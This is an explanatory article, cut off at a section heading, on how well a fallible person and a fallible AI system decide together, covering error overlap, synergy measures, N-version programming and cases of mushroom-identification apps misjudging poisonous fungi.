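# Joint human-AI performance when both the operator and the system are fallible

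## What joint performance means when both partners are fallible

Joint human-AI performance is the quality of the decisions that a person and an AI system reach together, compared with what each would have reached alone. Examples of such pairs are a doctor who reads scans with a detection program, a clerk who looks at a fraud score before blocking a payment, and a student who does exercises with a chatbot. The operator is the person in the pair, who usually makes the final decision. Most of these pairs are formed in the hope that each partner will catch the other's mistakes. When both partners are bad at the task, their joint performance depends heavily on whether their mistakes cancel out, whether they coincide, and whether one partner's mistake causes the other's.

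In the summer of 2026, a Chinese family of three picked wild mushrooms that looked like *Termitomyces*, a popular edible fungus, and checked them with an AI identification app before cooking them. The app returned a "non-toxic" result, according to Global Times' *Boy almost dies after family eats poisonous mushrooms*. All three fell ill, and the nine-year-old son went into acute liver failure and needed eight days of hospital care. In a Chinese report of what seems to be the same case, 人民日报健康客户端's *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), the parent claimed years of experience in picking mushrooms and used the AI only as an extra precaution. The app was meant to check the parent's judgment, but both mistook the poisonous mushrooms for edible ones. A Prague hospital also treated a patient who had eaten a death cap after an app recommended it as edible, as ČT24's *Aplikace označila jedovatou muchomůrku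 za jedlou. Lékaři varují před houbařením s AI* reported.

### Low competence

Low competence means an error rate higher than the task allows, either across the whole task or in one class of cases. The parent's years of picking do not show whether the parent's competence is low, since a person can know the common edible species well and still be unable to identify a poisonous look-alike.

*A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens from Victoria, Australia. An expert mycologist confirmed each specimen's identity. The best app named 49% correctly and the other two 35% each. For poisonous specimens, the scores ranged from 30% to 44%. The confidence intervals are enormous, from 0 to 100% for the best app's overall score, so the ranking of the three deserves little weight. A newer test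 of twelve tools, which SeniorActu's *Champignons identifiés par l'IA* dates to February 2026, found that the best was wrong in nearly 15% of cases. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* reports that the worst was wrong in more than 90%. An error rate of 15% would be acceptable for naming garden flowers on a walk, but it is far too high for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

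The requirement also shifts with the user's question. 世界新聞網's *「AI認證無毒」 浙江男吃野菇爆腎衰竭送ICU搶救*, an article about a man whose kidneys failed after an AI had judged his mushrooms non-toxic, describes a test in which a reporter showed an AI system five wild mushrooms over a video call. The system misidentified two of the five species, which is a poor result for identification, but it advised against eating any of them, which is a good result for preventing poisoning, at least for these five. A blanket warning never to eat wild mushrooms would have prevented poisoning equally well, but it would not have helped anyone looking for edible ones.

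Three harder examples put pressure on the definition.

Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and 36 of its 50 errors fall within one group of 40 cases. It is right 10% of the time in that group and 98.5% of the time everywhere else. Its competence is low for the group but perhaps not elsewhere, so the definition has to allow for classes of cases. Each class must be one that somebody could pick out beforehand, without knowing the right answer. Otherwise "the cases it gets wrong" would count as a class, and every imperfect judge has an error rate of 100% on those. Mushrooms at the button stage and mushrooms half hidden by undergrowth are both valid classes, and the accuracy of identification apps drops sharply on both, according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*.

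A judge who answers yes/no questions correctly only 30% of the time has low competence, but the answers still carry information. Anyone who knows the judge's record can reverse every answer and be right 70% of the time. When yes and no are equally common, a judge who is right 50% of the time provides no information. Reversing the answers works only if there is a reliable record of past answers and there are only two options. With sixteen options, learning that an answer is probably wrong still leaves fifteen to choose from.

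The last example is an operator who is poor at the task but good at noticing when the machine has failed. Suppose that on yes/no questions the operator alone is right 55% of the time and the machine 70%. After seeing the machine's answer and working, the operator rejects 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Rejecting one answer leaves only the other, so the pair is right in 63% + 18% = 81% of cases. This is possible because answering and checking are separate tasks with separate error rates, and checking a solution can be easier than finding one. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes a similar character, Jack, a mathematics student who uses a free chatbot that makes plausible mistakes. He demands alternative computations, tries edge cases and compares the results with his textbook. Jack is an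 illustration, not evidence that such operators are common. On tasks with many possible answers, rejecting the machine's answer would not tell him the right one, so he would also need another way to find it.

### Three yardsticks

Judging how well a person and a machine perform together requires measuring the person alone, the machine alone, and the pair on the same kind of cases. If any of these measurements is missing, the result is hard to interpret. A study that compares the pair only with the unaided person cannot show whether the person contributed anything, and a study of the machine alone cannot show what people will do with its advice.

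Augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone, though perhaps worse than the machine alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than the better of the two. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, define synergy formally under the name "complementary team performance". Let *L* be the loss, the average error over a set of cases; on yes/no questions this is just the share of wrong answers. The pair achieves complementary team performance when

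$$L_{\text{pair}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\, L_{\text{machine}}).$$

One of their experiments illustrates the difference between augmentation and synergy. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, first unaided and then with a model's estimate to adjust. One group, given only a table of facts about each house, was off by $251,282 on average unaided and by $160,095 with the model. The model alone was off by $163,080. This is a large augmentation, but synergy is doubtful because the pair's $2,985 advantage over the model was not statistically significant. A second group also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not. Their average error was $200,510 unaided and $148,009 with the model, a significant improvement on the model alone. Both partners made large errors, given that houses in the data set cost about $700,000 on average, but the pair still outperformed either alone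 when the person had information the model lacked.

It is much easier for a human-AI pair to outperform the person alone (augmentation) than to outperform the better of the two partners. According to Ferrario and colleagues, a meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments found that pairs often achieved the first but, on average, not the second.

### Four outcomes

The three scores don't show which cases each partner gets wrong, which matters most when both are weak. On each case, either both are right, only the person is right, only the machine is right, or both are wrong. Hemmer and colleagues give an invented example with 25 cases in which the machine errs on 13, the person on 15, and both on 5, so each is wrong more often than right. The table compares their example with a simpler one, in which two judges are each right 60% of the time on yes/no questions and their errors are statistically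 independent, meaning that knowing whether one has erred doesn't help predict whether the other has.

| Outcome | 25 cases, from Hemmer and colleagues | Two independent judges, each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2 | 36% |
| Only the person right | 8 | 24% |
| Only the machine right | 10 | 24% |
| Both wrong | 5 | 16% |

In the 25-case example, at least one partner has the right answer in 20 cases. If the operator always recognised the right answer when either partner had it, the pair's error rate would be 20%, compared with 52% for the machine alone and 60% for the operator alone. A more believable hypothetical pair makes 9 errors. Compared with the machine alone, this pair gains 3 cases where only the operator was right and 3 where both were wrong but discussion produced the right answer. It loses 2 cases that the machine alone would have got right. Overall, it makes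 4 fewer errors than the machine's 13.

The second column follows from multiplication. Both judges are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so exactly one is right with probability 0.48. On a yes/no question, these are the cases where they disagree. If the pair keeps every answer on which both agree, its score depends only on whose answer it takes in that 48%. Always taking the wrong answer gives 36%, and always taking the right one gives 84%. Flipping a coin gives 36% + 24% = 60%, the same as either judge alone, and so does always deferring to the machine or always ignoring it. In general, if the pair picks the right answer in a share *q* of the disagreements, it scores 0.36 + 0.48*q*, which is better than either judge alone only when *q* is above one half.

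Two equally good judges who exchange only a yes or a no cannot be more accurate together than either is alone. When they disagree, there is no majority, so to break the tie they need reasons, a measure of confidence, or a feature of the case that shows which of them is better suited to it.

Even bare answers give the pair some information. When the judges agree, which happens in 52% of cases, they are right 69% of the time (36/52); when they disagree, each is as likely to be right as the other. An operator who can postpone or refuse a decision can therefore act only when the two agree. For example, a mushroom picker and an app might each misjudge 40% of poisonous mushrooms and 40% of edible ones. If the picker eats only what both judge edible, 16% of the poisonous mushrooms get through instead of 40%, but 64% of the edible ones are thrown away. If half of all the mushrooms are poisonous,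 overall accuracy is still exactly 60%, but more of the errors are edible mushrooms thrown away, which does less harm than eating poisonous ones.

The parent in the Chinese case presumably had something like this rule in mind. Its benefit depends on the 16% figure, which assumes that the two judges make errors independently. If the same mushrooms fool both judges, 40% of the poisonous ones still get through, and the second opinion adds only reassurance. A toxic species that looks like *Termitomyces* could plausibly fool both an experienced person and an image-matching program, though it is a guess that this happened to the family in the Chinese case.

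### The argument for pairing two weak judges

The case for putting two poor judges together can now take the form of four premises and a conclusion.

1. The two fail on different cases.
2. When they differ, the right one tends to prevail.
3. Neither makes the other worse.
4. The operator combines their judgements without counting the same evidence twice.

So the pair errs less than either of its members.

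There are decent reasons to expect the operator and the system to fail on different cases. Hemmer and colleagues attribute such differences to unequal information and unequal capabilities. An experienced mushroom picker can use the smell, the texture, the season and whatever the mushroom is growing on, none of which reaches the app, while the app has a library of more species than most people could memorise. But two fallible judges may still fail on the same cases. If each is right 60% of the time, both may be wrong on anywhere from none to 40% of cases. At 40%, they are wrong on exactly the same cases, so choosing between their answers can't help. In an image-labelling experiment by the same researchers, people working alone were wrong about 30% of the time and the machine 27%, in both conditions. In one condition, both were wrong on about 20% of the images, and the pair's error rate was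 24.7%. In the other, a differently trained machine and a suitable choice of images cut the shared errors to about 2%, and the pair's error rate was 14.6%.

The premise that the right answer tends to prevail can fail even when the partners' errors differ widely. In the 60% example, if the wrong judge is more persuasive and wins six disagreements in ten, the pair scores 55%, which is worse than either member alone. The share of disagreements that the right answer must win also rises when the partners are unequal. If the person is right 60% of the time and the machine 80%, again independently, exactly one of them is right in 44% of cases, and in 32 of those 44 it is the machine. Always deferring to the machine scores 80%, so the pair achieves synergy only if the right answer wins more than 73% of the disagreements.

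Both of these calculations take the four outcomes as given. But the table comes from separate tests, and people may perform differently once they see the machine's advice. There is experimental evidence that the third premise fails in this way. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases, with and without AI predictions and annotations, and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for the emergencies and low concern for the rest. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Separate tests would have missed this harm and made the partners look complementary, because the algorithm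 struggled with cases that nurses handled easily when working alone. Participants got those same cases wrong when they saw the misleading prediction. The effect is large, but the researchers are promoting their own method for testing people and machines together, and nearly all the participants were students, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a working ward.

This kind of harm can extend beyond the judgement itself. The medical review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* warns that recognition apps may create false reassurance, leading people to delay seeing a doctor, but it does not measure this risk.

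Counting evidence twice does harm mainly by making the operator overconfident. In the 60% example, two independent judges who agree are right 69% of the time. If both relied on the same misleading photograph, or the machine merely repeated what the operator had told it, their agreement may be no more reliable than one opinion, which is right 60% of the time. The answer is the same in either case, but an operator who proceeds at 65% and waits at 60% will go ahead when waiting was the right choice. The fourth premise therefore matters little when the pair only has to pick yes or no, but it matters a good deal when the pair must weigh the two judgements against other evidence or decide whether it knows enough to act.

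Synergy can also arise in ways the premises don't cover. They describe only a choice between two existing answers, which leaves out the 3 cases in the 25-case example where both partners started wrong and ended right. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant cancer and a machine that finds no cancer. The patient actually has a benign tumour, which the pair identifies only after combining the patient's history with the regions of the scan that the machine picked out. This can happen only when there are more than two options or a number to estimate. If two judges are both wrong on a yes/no question, they have given the same answer, so nothing in their exchange prompts either to look again.

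### An objection to synergy as a standard

Ferrario and colleagues argue that a pair's synergy is little guide to whether anyone should rely on it. In their formal version, synergy is a yes/no property of a pair on a given set of cases, and establishing it requires the right answers, which a picker holding an unidentified mushroom does not have. The property is also relative, so "even very unskilled humans and highly inaccurate AIs" can achieve it by making fewer errors together than either makes alone. Two judges with error rates of 40% who reach 35% as a pair have synergy, but they are still wrong too often for anyone to safely eat the mushrooms they approve. A gain over the whole set can also hide a loss in one subgroup, much as the system with 950 right answers hid its bad group of 40. Nor is synergy necessary for reliability. If the machine never errs, no pair can beat it, and an operator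 who always defers to it is perfectly reliable without synergy.

The yes/no form also leaves out the size of the gain and the resources used to achieve it. In the house-price experiment, both groups beat the model on average error, one by $2,985 and the other by $15,071, and on that measure alone both would count as successes. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the resources used from the gain. If Δ is the amount by which the pair beats its better member, *c* the resources used in working together (in staff hours, say) and λ the smallest improvement an institution will accept per unit of those resources, then synergy is efficient when Δ − λ*c* is above zero. A hospital and a classroom may reasonably choose different values of λ for the same task.

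Part of the objection is less damaging than it sounds. Every accuracy score depends on right answers that arrive later, and people sensibly use past scores to decide what to trust next. The yes/no form is also easy to replace. Hemmer and colleagues already measure how much of the possible gain a pair realises, and Ferrario and colleagues concede that a continuous measure would leave their core argument untouched. The remaining problem is that the measure compares the pair with its better member. This is serious when both partners are weak, because the pair can beat its better member and still fall short of what the task requires.

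Ferrario and colleagues want to treat a record of synergy as one piece of evidence that a pair is a reliable process, rather than as the gold standard. Other evidence would include validation under the conditions of actual use, results for each relevant subgroup, training of the operators, and monitoring after every update of the machine. On this view, even an unreliable machine can belong to a reliable pair if its poor record triggers scrutiny and review that limit its influence on the final answer. They support the proposal with three imagined cases, including Jack's, but no data, so it is still unknown whether this additional evidence would identify the pairs that go on to do well.

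## Do people and machines fail on the same cases?

The argument for pairing two weak judges depends on the premise that they fail on different cases. A judge who is wrong 40% of the time may be wrong on most cases of one kind and hardly any of another, so the pair's performance depends on whether the partner has trouble with the same kind.

Case difficulty is the probability that a given judge fails on a given case. It is a probability because the same judge can miss something in the evening that would have been obvious in the morning. Difficulty depends on the judge as much as on the case. A mushroom photographed from above may be very hard for an app to identify but easy for a picker who can dig it up and look at the base of the stem. A person and a machine have complementary blind spots when the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other, so one is often right where the other is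 wrong. If the same cases are hard for both, their blind spots are redundant and neither can correct the other.

### A formula for joint failure

Suppose that on a particular case the machine fails with probability $p_M$ and the person with probability $p_H$. If neither sees the other's answer, both fail on it with probability $p_M \times p_H$. Averaging that product over all cases gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{machine fails}) \times P(\text{person fails}) + \operatorname{cov}(p_M, p_H).$$

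The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties across cases. It is positive when the cases that are hard for one partner tend to be hard for the other, negative when they tend to be easy for the other, and zero when the two difficulties are unrelated. It is one measure of error overlap, the degree to which person and machine fail on the same cases. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applied the formula to breast screening, where a program marks features on an X-ray film that the human reader should examine.

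Suppose two judges each fail on 10% of the half of cases they find easy and 70% of the half they find hard, or 40% overall. If they find the same cases hard, they both fail on 1% of the easy half and 49% of the hard half, or 25% overall. If each finds easy what the other finds hard, they both fail on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of cases. If the difficulties are unrelated, they both fail on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The covariance of their failures is therefore plus 9 percentage points, minus 9 points and zero, respectively. The table shows the consequences for yes/no questions.

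| | Same cases hard | Difficulties unrelated | Opposite cases hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 25% | 16% | 7% |
| One right, one wrong | 30% | 48% | 66% |
| Both right | 45% | 36% | 27% |
| Accuracy when the two agree | 64% | 69% | 79% |
| Pair's accuracy if the right answer wins 70% of disagreements | 66% | 70% | 73% |
| Pair's accuracy if the right answer wins 40% of disagreements | 57% | 55% | 53% |

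When a person and a machine fail on different cases, their agreement is more trustworthy, but they also disagree much more often. The extra disagreements help only if the pair usually settles on the right answer. If it usually settles on the wrong one, the pair does better when both fail on the same cases, because they disagree less often.

Even in the first column the second judge helps, since both are wrong on 25% of cases while each alone is wrong on 40%. Strigini and colleagues distinguish two benefits, redundancy and diversity. Redundancy helps because some errors are lapses of attention, and two people are less likely to both lapse on a case than one person is to lapse on it. Diversity comes from differences in what each judge finds hard. In the first column, the correlation between the judges' difficulties is 1, but the correlation between their actual errors is only 0.375 because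 the lapses are random. A reported "error correlation" can mean either of these or something else, so two published figures may not be comparable.

The formula assumes that once the case is fixed, the two failures are independent. "The case" must therefore include everything that both partners look at. If a picker and an app judge the same blurred photograph, the blur is part of the case, and leaving it out would leave the link between their errors unexplained. The assumption also fails once the operator has seen the machine's answer, because wrong advice can change the operator's error rate. Strigini and colleagues doubted that the assumption held even in breast screening, because nothing forced readers to study the films before looking at the program's marks, as they were supposed to.

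When both partners have worked alone on the same cases, the covariance of their errors is easy to estimate by subtracting the product of their error rates from the share of cases that both got wrong. In the image-labelling experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, both would have been wrong on about 8% of cases if their errors had been independent. The actual shares in the two conditions were about 20% and 2%, so the covariances were about plus 12 and minus 6 percentage points.

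### Independent programmers with the same mistakes

The formula comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run at once, and a vote decides the output. Engineers hoped that versions written independently would also fail independently. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller derived the covariance formula for pairs of programs in 1989. In their model, two versions written by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, because a problem that is hard under one method may be easy under the other.

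*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version ran on a million randomly generated tests. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, more than one would have failed on about 127 tests. The actual number was 1,255, and eight versions failed together on two of those.

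One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, always on cases where the first also failed. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave very similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Shared difficulty is therefore a plausible explanation, but Knight and Leveson offer another: compilers and tests may catch one-off slips but miss common misconceptions.

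Knight and Leveson's experiment used a single small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but less reliable than the assumption of independence implies. Interest in the method has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

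Overlap multiplied the programs' joint failures by ten, but for two weak judges who are each wrong 40% of the time, it can multiply them by at most 2.5, from the 16% expected if their errors were independent to 40%. Overlap is also much easier to measure when failures are common. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence for software that must almost never fail. But if a picker and an app are each wrong on 40% of mushrooms, testing both on a few hundred specimens of known species would measure the overlap to within a few percentage points.

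### When a worse machine is the better partner

Strigini and colleagues point out that a detection program could be very useful if it were especially good at finding the cancers that readers find hardest, even if it were much worse at finding most others. Whether it is more useful than a program that is better overall depends on how the reader's and the program's answers are combined into one decision.

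Suppose the operator again fails on 10% of the easy half of cases and 70% of the hard half. Machine A has similar weaknesses but is somewhat better, failing on 5% and 55%, or 30% overall. Machine B fails on 65% of the cases the operator finds easy and 25% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. The operator and machine A both fail on 19.5% of cases, compared with 12% for the operator and machine B.

If the task is to notice things, machine B wins. A reader who examines every feature that either partner notices will overlook only the features that both miss. (The reader still has to classify those features correctly, and a program that marks too many will waste time and cause false alarms.)

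On yes/no questions the choice is less obvious, because someone has to settle the disagreements. If a share *q* of them are settled correctly, the pair's accuracy is 49.5% + 31% × *q* with machine A and 27% + 61% × *q* with machine B, so machine B makes the more accurate pair only if *q* is above 75%. At 70%, the pair with machine A is right 71.2% of the time and the pair with machine B 69.7%. But the pair with machine B beats its better member by nearly ten points, compared with about one for the pair with machine A, so an institution that chose by the size of this synergy would pick machine B and make more errors.

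A milder option is to keep one machine and adjust how readily it raises an alarm. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes findings that this helps most when the adjustment fits the user's strengths and weaknesses. For instance, a reader who tends to overlook cancers might want a program that rarely misses one, even if it raises more false alarms.

### Why error rates have to vary

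Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that some human-machine pairs cannot outperform their better member, however the operator combines the answers. They divide the cases into classes and assume that the pair's average loss in each class lies between the person's and the machine's. If the person is wrong 40% of the time in every class and the machine 30%, the pair must be wrong at least 30% of the time overall. Even when error rates vary between classes, the pair can outperform its better member only if each partner is the better one in at least one class.

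In one medical example, doctors and an algorithm rate the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. In half of the cases, the doctors are off by 1 grade on average and the algorithm by 0.35. In the other half, the doctors are off by 0.5 and the algorithm by 0.65. The algorithm is better overall, with an average error of 0.5 against the doctors' 0.75. Relying on whichever is more accurate in each half would reduce the error to 0.425. But if the doctors give their own judgement 90% of the weight where they are worse and 10% where they are better, the error rises to 0.79, so the pair does worse than either would alone despite having complementary strengths.

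The assumption about classes is reasonable when an operator chooses between answers or leans towards one of them, but it excludes some gains. If a doctor's rating is one grade too high and the algorithm's is one grade too low, their average is exactly right, so the pair's loss is lower than either partner's rather than between the two. The assumption also excludes cases where the radiologist and the machine are both wrong at first, but find the benign tumour through further exchange. The requirement that error rates vary therefore applies to pairs that select or weight answers, as most operators do when a machine gives them a recommendation.

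The classes may also be groups of people, such as patients of different ethnicities. Donahue and colleagues show that in their model a pair with synergy does worse for at least one group than the person did alone, because any weight on the machine's answer increases the loss for groups where the person was better. The operator could avoid this only by ignoring the machine completely for those groups.

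### Overlap in images and text

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image classifiers label the same pictures of 16 kinds of object, distorted with varying amounts of noise. They then estimated how strongly two judges' scores for a label were correlated, after allowing for what the picture really showed. The errors of people and machines overlapped, with a correlation of about 0.4, but less than those of two people (about 0.7) or two machines (between 0.65 and 0.75).

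As a result, a person paired with a less accurate machine could outperform two people when a statistical model combined the two judges' answers and stated confidence. But AlexNet, one of the weaker classifiers, was sometimes too inaccurate to be a better partner than a second person. A mixed pair beat both two people and two machines only when the person and the machine were fairly close in accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues calculate that this gap could be wider, though still limited, if the person's and the machine's errors were uncorrelated.

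Nobody in that experiment saw a machine's answer, so it measures how much information the two sets of judgements contain, not how an operator would use it. The classifiers learned from labelled photographs, and systems that learn largely from human writing may share more of people's mistakes than these classifiers did.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, let people use a machine's advice. Online workers judged whether beer reviews and Amazon book reviews were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose reviews and questions on which the machine was about as accurate as people. Its accuracy was 84% on both kinds of review and 65% on the logic questions. Seeing the machine's recommendation and confidence raised people's accuracy on beer reviews from 82% to 89%. The relative improvement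 was 20.1% on the logic questions but only 2.2% on the book reviews.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the small gain to error overlap, which they say was much stronger on the book reviews than on the other two tasks. There were few book reviews that people found hard and the machine got right. Alternatively, people may have had less to gain because they were already good at book reviews. In the pilot studies, they were right 85% of the time on book reviews and 67% on logic questions. A rough calculation from those studies suggests that this explains only part of the small gain, because the advice removed about an eighth of people's errors on the book reviews but about two fifths on each of the other tasks.

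The evidence for overlap is weaker than the explanation suggests. Bansal and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, and they observe that most people correctly judged most of the book reviews the machine got wrong, which is the opposite of what shared blind spots would produce. Their account does support the claim that the machine could seldom help where people needed it. The workers, who learned after every answer whether it was right, seem to have noticed this. In a coded sample of their comments, 30% said they mostly ignored the machine on book reviews, compared with 11% on the logic questions.

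### How much overlap an operator can afford

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when an operator can be sure of benefiting from a machine of uncertain quality. In their main model, the operator estimates a number, such as the effect a planned experiment will measure.

Let $\theta$ be the true value, $\phi_H$ the operator's estimate and $\phi_{AI}$ the machine's, all measured from their averages. The operator's estimate is already the best guess available without the machine. The operator now adds a fraction *b* of the machine's estimate, so that the new estimate is $\phi_H + b\,\phi_{AI}$. This reduces the mean squared error by

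$$2b\,\operatorname{Cov}(\theta-\phi_H,\ \phi_{AI}) - b^2\,\operatorname{Var}(\phi_{AI}).$$

The covariance here is between the machine's estimate and the operator's remaining error. If it isn't zero, a small enough *b* with the right sign makes the whole expression positive, because $b^2$ shrinks faster than *b*. So when the joint distribution is known, any machine helps if its output is correlated with the operator's remaining error, even if that output is uninformative about the truth. For example, if the machine reliably makes the same mistakes as the operator, the operator can subtract them by using a negative *b*.

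But finding the right *b* takes a record of past cases with true answers. A scientist can cheaply ask a language model to forecast a hundred experiments, whereas running them is expensive. Without the results, the scientist can see how closely the model's forecasts match her own but cannot tell why they match. Both may be following the truth, or both may be making the same mistake. Byun and Wilder separate the two possibilities:

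$$\operatorname{Cov}(\theta-\phi_H,\ \phi_{AI}) = u\,s - c.$$

Here *s* is the covariance of the machine's estimate with the true value, and *c* is the covariance of the machine's error with the operator's. *u* is the share of the variation in true values that the operator's estimates do not explain, so it is near 0 for an excellent operator and near 1 for one who is almost guessing.

Now suppose the operator knows only that the machine's covariance with the truth is at least $\delta$ and that the covariance of their errors is at most $\gamma$. A positive *b* that guarantees an improvement exists if and only if

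$$\gamma < u\,\delta.$$

If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive $\delta$ is enough. If they are positively correlated, the machine must be better or the operator worse to make up for the correlation. Byun and Wilder prove that a similar condition is sufficient when the operator decides whether to invest in a project.

A gain is much easier to guarantee when the operator is less competent. If the machine's estimates have a correlation of at least 0.3 with the truth, the correlation between the two partners' errors must be below about 0.10 to guarantee a gain for an expert who already explains 90% of the variation in true values. For a weak operator who explains 20%, the limit is about 0.63. The guaranteed gain can be small, though. With the true values and the machine's estimates both scaled to a variance of 1, the mean squared error for the weak operator falls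 by at least 7% if the errors are uncorrelated and by about 2.5% if their correlation is 0.26.

Byun and Wilder regard gains under positive correlation as a step towards automation, since those gains depend on the human being weak. They also measure gains against the operator alone, so they guarantee augmentation but not synergy. Their standard is strict because the rule has to work for the worst machine that the operator considers possible. An operator who accepts a likely gain rather than a guaranteed one could reasonably use the machine beyond the bound. A real operator would also have to apply the formula, or something close to it, whereas most people adjust by intuition.

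### Forecasts, and machines told to disagree

Byun and Wilder also measured how closely people's errors correlate with those of OpenAI's 2025 models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.963 on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts. It was 0.216 on 43 social science survey experiments, where people and the model had predicted effect sizes. Both correlations are positive, meaning that people and the models tended to err together, which is the difficult situation for the operator.

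The first figure deserves little weight, although it suggests almost total overlap. Both forecasters' errors are measured from the same outcome, which is either 0 or 1, so nearly all forecasts are too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. Two people who forecast at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have an error correlation of about 0.86 even if they shared no information or misconceptions. The mean squared errors are also strangely high, at 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model, when saying 50% every time would score 0.25. Reversed coding of the outcomes could produce such scores, but this is only a guess. Both problems are less serious in the survey experiments, so their more modest correlation is better evidence.

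Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model differ from people by changing its instructions. They told it to predict the human error and correct for it, to reason differently from a given human, to reason differently from its own first attempt, or to disregard background information. Across 12 combinations of instruction and data set, the correlation turned from positive to negative only once. On ForecastBench, it was 0.985 when the model was told to reason differently from a human and 0.967 when it was told to disregard the background. Both figures were slightly higher than with the plain instruction, so a model can evidently give new reasons for the same forecast.

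The exception was an instruction to make an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. On the survey experiments, it moved the correlation from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's own mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but combining its contrarian forecasts with people's reduced their mean squared error by about 6%, from 0.00524 to 0.00490. Combining people's forecasts with the ordinary model's reduced it by about 3%, to 0.00510. The less accurate but more different model was therefore the better one to combine with people's forecasts, though only slightly and on only 43 experiments. On ForecastBench, the same instruction cut the correlation to 0.498 and improved the combined forecast by less than 1%.

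A contrarian machine is useful only if it errs on different cases from the operator and also adds information. A machine that reversed the operator's forecast would have errors perfectly opposed to the operator's, but it would add no information. It would fail the bound's requirement that $\delta$ be above zero, because its covariance with the truth would be negative whenever the operator's was positive.

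Byun and Wilder conclude that developers should train models to complement people, because instructions given after training are unreliable. Steyvers and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues had earlier suggested similar approaches, such as changing what the model is rewarded for or accounting for human mistakes during training. Shared errors fell in the image-labelling experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, which is encouraging, but the researchers changed both the training and the choice of images, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from training.

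## Which partner prevails when they disagree

On yes/no questions, a pair that keeps every answer on which its members agree has an accuracy of

$$A_{\text{pair}} = P(\text{both right}) + q \times P(\text{disagree}),$$

where *q*, as before, is the share of disagreements that end with the right answer. The identity holds whether the partners settle them by argument, by coin toss or by habit. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output or to miss what it fails to flag, lowers *q* whenever an operator gives up a right answer for the machine's wrong one.

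Suppose the machine is the better partner. It is right when both are right and when only the machine is right, so the pair matches it when

$$q^* = \frac{P(\text{only the machine right})}{P(\text{disagree})}.$$

If an operator is right 55% of the time and a machine is right 75% of the time, with independent errors, then only the machine is right in 0.75 × 0.45 = 33.75% of cases and only the operator in 0.55 × 0.25 = 13.75%, so they disagree in 47.5%. To match the machine's accuracy, the operator must choose the right answer in 33.75/47.5, or about 71%, of disagreements. An operator who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin lowers the pair's accuracy to 65%, ten points below the machine alone.

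If $a_M$ and $a_H$ are the machine's and the person's accuracies and *D* is the share of cases on which they disagree, the break-even point is

$$q^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_M - a_H}{2D}.$$

The share of disagreements that the pair must resolve correctly to match its more accurate member, *q*\*, rises with the gap in accuracy between them and falls as the disagreement rate, *D*, increases. If the operator is right 55% of the time and the machine 75%, *D* can lie anywhere between 20% and 70%. At 20%, the operator is never right when the machine is wrong, so *q*\* is 100% and synergy is impossible. At 70%, the two are never both wrong, and *q*\* falls to 64%.

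When the two disagree, the operator must decide whether to insist or defer. In the example with independent errors, cases where only the machine is right are 2.45 times as common as cases where only the operator is right. For the pair to do better than the machine alone, the operator must therefore be more than 2.45 times as likely to insist on a right answer as on a wrong one. If the operator insists in 60% of the disagreements where the operator is right and 20% of those where the operator is wrong, the pair is right 76.5% of the time. If the second figure rises to 30%, the pair's accuracy falls to 73.1%, which is lower than if the operator always deferred.

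### Why low skill may harm twice

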